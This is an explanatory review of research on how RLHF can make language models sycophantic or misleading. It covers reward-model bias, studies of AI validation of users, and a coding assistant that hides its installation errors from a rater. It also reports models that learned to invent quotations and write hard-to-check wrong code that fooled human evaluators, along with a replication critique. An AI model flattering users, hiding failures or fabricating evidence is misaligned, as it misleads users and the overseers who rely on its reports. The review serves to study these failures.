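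The effect also depends on the starting rate. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 2.7% at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is almost no amplification when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. But a low starting rate protects the model only when β is small. At β = 5, the same difference in reward would raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

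### Where the weight comes from

The weight w comes from transmission to another host for *Toxoplasma* and from human approval for a chatbot. When the person who approves a response is also the person it addresses, the response can increase its own weight by changing that person's judgment.

The shared form of the equations is weak evidence of a deeper similarity between chatbots and parasites. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation follows from definitions and does not predict anything by itself. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know that, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the equation to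 derive a common framework for natural selection, Bayesian updating and many of the algorithms that train neural networks, which makes the framework too broad to single out manipulation.

Shapira and colleagues' theorem is more informative because it specifies w. Biologists observing a population often have to infer fitness from which variants increased, but a developer can score a sample of responses before training and estimate which behaviours will spread. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a way to do this for features such as formatting, using only a sample of the policy's responses and their scores under the old and new reward models.

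A behaviour can also spread without anyone rewarding it, if it tends to occur in the same responses as something people do reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept every response's chance of reward fixed and varied only how much of a trait each response had. The trait followed a different course in each version, even though reward followed the same one. Similarly, raters who like a friendly tone could make a model more sycophantic without caring whether it agrees with them, if its friendly answers were also the ones that agreed.

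### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, the weight exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in a behaviour is approximately β × Cov(g, r). Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses score higher, on average, than corrections.

Under strong optimisation pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear and tactful, scores 5. The average is 1 for agreement and 0.5 for correction. At β = 0.1, agreement rises from 30% to 31%. At β = 1, it falls to 7%, because the model now gives the excellent corrections most of the time. Shapira and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that more optimisation does not always mean more sycophancy. It can increase sycophancy if the rare high-scoring responses are the ones that agree.

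### How comparisons become scores

The theorem takes the rewards as given, but a reward model has to learn them from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. So the earlier example, in which agreement earned 1 more reward, describes raters who choose agreement over correction 73% of the time.

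Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to favour responses that match a user's views. A reward model learns this preference from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, do not directly show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias using only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correction. For each pair, they convert the probability P that a rater chooses the agreeing response to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and then average the log-odds over all pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction.

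The bias is towards whatever each user believes, so it can favour users on both sides of a debate. A developer who collected equal numbers of prompts from each side could still train a reward model that favours agreeing with the user.

Raters can also choose agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that gives it a lower average score than correction. Imagine a user who wrongly believes that their chest pain is only indigestion. Nine in ten agreeing responses add that the user should see a doctor if the pain continues, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to ignore the pain and wins 1% of the time. Agreement therefore wins 54% of comparisons. But the gap in scores depends on the log-odds of winning, which are about 0.41 for a 60% chance and −4.60 for a 1% chance, so agreement scores roughly 0.09 lower on average. Shapira and colleagues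 prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison, as long as the odds against it are high enough in the rare cases where it loses.

This offers less protection than it might seem to, because the average score determines the outcome only when pressure is weak. At β = 1 in the same example, the response that tells the user to ignore the pain almost disappears, but milder forms of agreement become more common, and total agreement rises from 30% to 37%.

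Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, because some patterns of choices can't be reproduced by any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which their measure shows a bias towards agreement, yet the best-fitting scores favour correction. They also prove that a strong enough bias still produces a reward gap in the expected direction, and that how strong it must be depends on how badly the scores fit the choices.

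### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used three public models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The questions came from collections including TruthfulQA and the trivia set TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

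For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. It was similar for all three reward models, so the largest was not noticeably better at rewarding corrections.

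Corrections scored higher on most prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, therefore takes the work to show that bias in the comparison data determines whether RLHF increases or decreases sycophancy.

The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. The researchers did not control for length or emotional tone, so a reward model that scored encouraging answers higher might have appeared to reward agreement. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. In one template the user suggested the correct answer, and another prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, so there was no fact to correct.

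The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test whether this tilt towards agreement or correction predicted behaviour. A model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If agreeing answers always outscored corrections, a model that agreed 30% of the time would give the user an agreeing answer 51% of the time with N = 2, and 76% with N = 4. In general, the change in a behaviour g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the one in question.

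The researchers grouped the prompts by tilt and sampled ordinary responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. Some connection was likely, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the responses. But the result also shows that a tilt measured on one model's scripted answers can predict how sycophancy changes in another model's ordinary answers, which makes it harder to attribute the tilt entirely to the style of the scripts.

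Evidence from training itself is more limited. One model was more sycophantic after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, than before it. This comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show that the bias in the reward caused the difference.

The theorem about training also describes an ideal case, in which the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, the policy can set its probabilities separately for every prompt, and training finds the exact optimum. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training it to praise poems might also change how it answers questions about tax. Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors, which training can exploit. The best-of-N formula doesn't assume perfect training, but best-of-N changes only which response the user sees, not the model.

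### A stand-in for the rater

In most RLHF training, no person reads the response being rewarded. Raters influence the model through choices they made earlier, usually about other responses.

A flattering response can earn a reward without flattering anyone at the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that inherit an association between agreement and approval, and so give higher scores to responses that mirror the user's views.

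Reward models also have biases that did not come from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, and found systematic differences in the values they favoured. The inherited biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and quantity of the preference data. The policy's behaviour may therefore partly reflect what the reward model learned from text before it was trained on any rater's choices.

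This complicates role merger. Some responses that earn undeserved rewards would also please or mislead a rater, but others exploit an error in the reward model and would leave a rater unimpressed or confused. A high score alone doesn't show which kind a response is, so a developer who wants to know whether a model has learned to influence people has to show its responses to people.

The reward model, which stands in for raters during training, also makes it harder for them to correct their earlier judgments. A rater who learns to recognise flattery after the comparisons are over cannot lower its reward unless the developer collects new comparisons and updates the reward model. By then, training has already adapted the policy to the raters' earlier preferences, so its flattery may be more common or more convincing.

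## Do people reward answers that agree with them?

Whether RLHF makes a model more sycophantic depends partly on how people rate agreement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published an influential early study of this question. They first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

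### What crowdworkers chose

The companies had trained all five chatbots partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using only these labels predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

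Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. With everything else equal, no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped. But training can magnify a small preference. If agreement wins 56% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of 0.24. If every agreeing response had that advantage, training would raise the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 35% at β = 1, and to 59% at β = 5.

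The researchers also tested whether reward models and crowdworkers would favor persuasive agreement over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, a model instructed to agree with the user wrote 4,096 responses, and a reward model picked the best. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

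These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Their errors show that a well-written falsehood can persuade someone other than the user. The test does not measure how much more appealing the falsehood would be to someone who already believed it.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often than ordinary ones did. But its choices were less sycophantic still when the researchers first added a request for truthfulness to the conversation. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, including biased feedback. In another test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick from 4,096 of its responses. On the hardest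 misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, so the reward model often scored sycophantic responses above truthful ones.

### Advice about one's own behaviour

A person who asks whether they treated a friend badly has a stake in the answer and usually no way to check whether it is correct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

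Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the figure is in percentage points. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists the counts for the advice requests. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the user 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for people. That is a gap of 48 points, and more than twice the human rate. On the forum posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate there was zero by design, so a percentage increase over it would be meaningless. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The headline figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

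The size of the gap also depends on which replies count. The researchers excluded neutral replies and those that endorsed the user only by implication, because human annotators could not reliably tell them apart. This removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests, and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of theirs, and people in about 12%. The models' rate was still about twice as high, but the gap shrank to 13 percentage points, and two of the 11 models were roughly level with people.

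Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect the people who receive them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum. They read either a reply from GPT-4o that defended them or a version rewritten to agree with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

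The table shows the average rating after validation minus the average rating after criticism. Trust was rated from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Participants' ratings | First imagined-dilemma experiment | Conversation about their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.42 | +0.46 |
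| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.54 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.29 | +0.45 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing one's own behaviour. Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a letter to the other person. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% after validation.

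Validation thus changed how people judged themselves and also earned higher ratings from them, and this combination makes role merger a concern. Validation changed people's judgment about half as much in the live conversation as in the imagined dilemma, but its advantage in ratings was no smaller. A developer who saw only the ratings therefore could not tell how much a model had influenced its users.

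Knowing that the advice came from an AI did not protect people from its influence. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who were told that an AI had written the same words, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them. Validation had a stronger effect on participants who considered its source objective, and people did not seem to find the validating model less objective than the critical one. In the preprint's analysis of participants' written impressions, 7% described the validating model as objective or unbiased, and 8% described the critical one that way.

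The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval, but without that comparison it is unclear whether participants were rewarding validation or punishing condemnation. The problem is worst in the live conversations. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved reasonably and had good reason to give the critical model a lower rating when it condemned them. Its responses still scored roughly 5 out of 7 for quality, so participants did not reject criticism outright.

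The experiments also recorded participants' intentions immediately after the advice, not what they later did. Each participant judged only one model, which is more like pressing thumbs-up on a single response than making the side-by-side comparisons that paid raters make. In those comparisons, a fairer alternative might make flattery easier to notice.

### What users of Claude rated highly

Ratings from a real product avoid the artificial choice between praise and condemnation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at conversations on Claude.ai that could disempower the user. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured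 the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude could give the user false beliefs. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe, and validating a questionable belief is moderate.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write messages that ought to express the user's own values.

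Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form was potential for reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

To study the link with approval, the researchers used conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

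This is evidence that people approve of such conversations, but not that they approve because of the disempowering part. The classifier flagged whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the exchange that led to the flag. We also don't know how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. People who submit feedback may be unusual, and they may rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code. The classifier was also imprecise: over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so some "moderate" cases may have been mild.

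A conversation with potential for disempowerment may also do no harm. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message, and likes the result, may have received the help they wanted. In the cases of value judgment distortion, users almost always asked for the verdict, and the researchers accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

They also found a few cases in which harm seemed to have occurred. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, so a later rating would probably not have revealed the harm.

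A further test partly addressed the missing counterfactual by comparing different responses to the same artificial prompts. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the response with more potential to disempower higher than the alternative. But these scores came from a model rather than from the person seeking advice.

### Different verdicts for the person who asks

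A model that defends bad behaviour may be flattering the user, or it may apply a lenient standard to everyone. Comparisons with human advice cannot separate these explanations. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by giving seven models the same Reddit posts twice, first asking each model to evaluate an unnamed narrator and then presenting the post as the user's own.

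The models often dropped their criticism of the narrator when they addressed the user. Across 200 posts about personal conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator at fault 94% of the time, but dropped 27.7% of those criticisms when it addressed the user. Llama 3.3 dropped the most, 46.3%, and GPT-5 dropped 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were rare, so random variation between responses cannot explain the pattern.

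In one example, a narrator serving on a jury recognised the defendant as someone they disliked from college and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when it evaluated the narrator, but it told the user that the experience must have been surprising and mentioned that jurors should be impartial.

Telling the models how the user felt widened the gap. When the system instructions described the user as lonely, the rate of dropped criticisms rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points across the models. Distress added 10.3 points and joy 7.8. On a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed with an opinion rarely switched to endorsing it. Sad or distressed users more often received a reply that took no position.

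However, only the first request explicitly asked for an evaluation. The second contained just the post. A reply that comforted the user without mentioning fault counted as a withdrawn criticism, even if the user had never asked for a verdict, so the results combine flattery with ordinary tact. They still show that many of the lenient replies were not due to lenient standards, because the same models criticised the same behaviour in someone else.

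### Which stage of training produces sycophancy?

Li and colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show whether rewards caused the difference. If approval were the only source of sycophancy, models should first become sycophantic during preference optimisation, the stage that includes RLHF. Sycophancy should be absent from the base model, which only predicts text, and from a model that has since been trained only to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

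*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic before RLHF. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. In 2026, Genadi and colleagues found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models barely gave way.

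Yao and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from counting how often models change their answers. This mixes how much a user's claim influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer. To separate them, the researchers used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The lead of its answer over a wrong option is

lead = log p(model's answer) − log p(wrong option)

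and the push is how much of this lead disappears when the user endorses the wrong option. The model switches to that option only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. The right answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is about 2.1, so a user's claim that shifts the lead by 3 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer. If further training raises the right answer to 98% and lowers the wrong one to 1%, the lead becomes 4.6, and the same shift no longer changes the answer. The second model looks more independent, but the user's claim shifts its lead just as much.

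One study tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five families and at different stages of training. Every base model already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. Of 200 comparisons between base models and their finished versions, 196 pointed in the same direction. But naming an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of what looks like deference is a response to seeing an option mentioned.

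Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave them up more often than its base model did. The finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user's second message instead named a wrong answer, the models with further training switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases, compared with 12 to 52% when the same claim appeared alongside the original question.

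This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation. A model can learn to back down by imitating example conversations in which the assistant politely does so, without anyone rating the model's own responses. Approval could still play an indirect role, since developers may choose examples because people like them, or take them from models shaped by earlier feedback.

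Preference optimisation then had opposite effects in the two model families that the researchers could follow stage by stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the tendency to give way kept growing in OLMo-2, but in Tülu-3 it was at its strongest and preference optimisation reduced it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that the effect of preference training depends on what the comparisons reward. It is not direct evidence about human approval, because AI models can also make the comparisons.

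These tests covered short factual answers from fairly small models, not the personal advice that Cheng and colleagues' participants rated. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues observed that Claude 2, a larger model, was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They reasoned that training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it. The sycophancy remained after training, so the rewards helped to preserve it.

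## Does training on paid raters' judgments teach models to mislead the raters?

Paid raters may approve a wrong answer that looks right if they have too little time or information to find the error. This differs from sycophancy, which appeals to someone who already has an opinion. Raters often have no opinion about the work they check, such as a summary of a long document or a piece of code.

### What the rater cannot see

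Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did. In one example, a software assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. The rater judges the assistant from a log of messages. If the assistant installs CUDA in the normal way, the log shows whether the installation succeeded. The assistant can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

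The table lists each outcome's actual value to the rater and its apparent value to a rater who sees only the log.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error reported | Driver installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
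| Assistant stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure produces the same log as a decision to stop after the driver. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, the log seems to be worth −2, the average of −5 for the hidden failure and 1 for stopping. That is better than the −4 for a failure the assistant reports.

Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time. Reporting errors is then worth 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5. RLHF maximises the apparent value, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. This can happen even if the rater is not naive. With these values, hiding errors still seems better to the rater unless they suspect a hidden failure more than five-sixths of the time.

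Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when a model causes the rater to overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's work, and so looks better. Their definition does not require the model to intend this.

A more suspicious rater can create a different problem. Suppose that installing CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a driver-only log hides a failure will value that log at −4.4. Openly trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, which is worse than stopping but looks better to this rater. The assistant therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing. This is an example of what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, in which a model does worse work to give the rater a fuller picture of it.

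"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur if the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value grows. That difference equals the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. So the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification.

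The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the model changes. Once the assistant always hides its errors, a driver-only log always means a failure. A rater who learned this would value the log at −5, and the assistant would no longer gain by hiding errors. But a reward model trained on earlier comparisons would still reward it for hiding them.

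Lang and colleagues tried adjusting the training procedure to account for what the rater can't see, using four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. The adjusted procedure produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show which the rater would prefer.

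In these examples, the log depends only on what happened. A chatbot has more influence over its rater, because it also writes the explanation that the rater reads.

### Testing models on real evaluators

An incentive to mislead does not show how far training will follow it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after training. They distinguished three rewards:

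- **True reward:** whether the answer is correct.
- **Human reward:** whether a person with limited time judges it to be correct.
- **Training reward:** the automatic score that stands in for human judgment during training.

The researchers wanted to know whether increasing the training reward would make answers more correct or only make people more likely to approve them.

They used two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a set that averaged 34.

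The reading model was a version of Llama 2, and the programming model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder. Each had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate example answers, then used PPO to increase the training reward.

They ran the reading experiment with two reward models. One was specific to the task and was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other was general and was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit prompts and choose between two models' responses.

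For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the evaluators' correlation of 0.63 with one another, which made it a good stand-in for human ratings.

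The evaluators were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, who judged the reading answers, and 10 university students with Python experience, who judged the programs. The researchers had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless or, in the reading task, agreed with the model too readily.

Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. A correct judgment in the reading task earned $3, and an incorrect one earned $1.50. The payment for judging a program ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct judgment. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

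### More approval, but not more accuracy

The researchers compared the models on 250 questions per task. Human approval rose in all three experiments, but accuracy barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the reading model trained with the general reward.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
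| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fairer, because the trained model's mistakes can't simply have come from harder questions. In the first experiment, evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

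The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained model. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds versus 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is statistically weaker, partly because it comes from only ten people.

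Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the models more misleading.

In the reading task, however, the true reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so improving the arguments did not raise the reward. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. The experiment therefore changed two things at once, since it rewarded correct answers and stopped rewarding persuasive arguments.

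### How wrong answers became convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model could switch from defending one answer to defending the other within a single argument. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to notice. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer.

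One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of precise figures about the economic benefits. An evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

After RLHF, the programming model's incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, typically three to five, even though those tests had not appeared in training. Before RLHF, incorrect programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier program passed 58.3%. But the earlier program was easier to recognise as wrong because its code was divided into clear parts, one of which contained the error.

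Incorrect programs also became harder to read. They had more complicated paths through the code and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). They contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as trying to read past the end of a list. When evaluators could not follow the code, they relied on simple tests, which the programs passed.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Rewarding a model when its programs pass two easy tests leads it to write more programs that pass easy tests, including incorrect ones. People who check programs with easy tests will then approve more of the incorrect ones.

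The researchers also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. The type of detector they used had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. The model may still have represented the errors internally in a way this detector could not pick up.

### A model that had not read the story

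Many people took these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF because Wen and colleagues described their method as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the experiment and began by running the published code for the reading task with the general reward model. They reproduced the main training pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

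But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The released pre-RLHF model already chose B 88.5% of the time. Because of this bias, they inspected the code and found two problems.

The code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. It answered no for about 86 to 88% of examples.

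The reward model had even less information. It scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, without the story. The task-specific reward model wasn't given the story either. An appendix to the original paper lists that model's inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

A policy without access to the relevant part of a story can only guess the answer, and a reward model without access to any of the story cannot distinguish accurate quotations from invented ones. Training therefore did little to make correct answers more common, but convincing arguments could still earn higher scores. The policy also had to choose an answer, so it could not earn a reward by stating that it lacked the information.

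Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. Llama 2 could not process such long texts, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts. The policy now had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the reward model's instructions distinguished quotations that matched the story word for word from those that did not.

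This time RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. A training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%, so the gain is large but its exact size is uncertain. The reward rose along with accuracy.

### What the repeat experiment can and cannot explain

The researchers had changed the information, the model and the prompts at the same time. To isolate the effect of the information, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories.

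However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the information was missing again. The new model or the new prompts must have removed that pattern, and Chandna and colleagues did not test which. This makes the original result look fragile, and it contradicts their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information. The warning about unmatched quotations may have mattered, since invented quotations were one of the original model's main tactics.

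Their test also counted a model as exploiting the reward only if its accuracy fell. But a model can become more misleading without losing accuracy if people approve its wrong answers more often. That was the main finding of the original human study, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. They argue that a model would probably have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, which is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect on people.

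They also did not retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward, though they saw no reason it would avoid the same problems. Their computing budget was limited, and each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

For programming, the researchers inspected the setup but did not repeat the training. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Missing instructions could make a model write complicated code to cover several possibilities, and a tight limit could favour dense code that is hard to read. These faults might explain part of the result, but the researchers said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it.

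The criticism of the reading task also applies less to the programming result. The reward came from running each program on real tests, so it contained some information about correctness. It was weak because it used only the two easiest tests, a choice meant to imitate how people checked programs.

### The original researchers' reply

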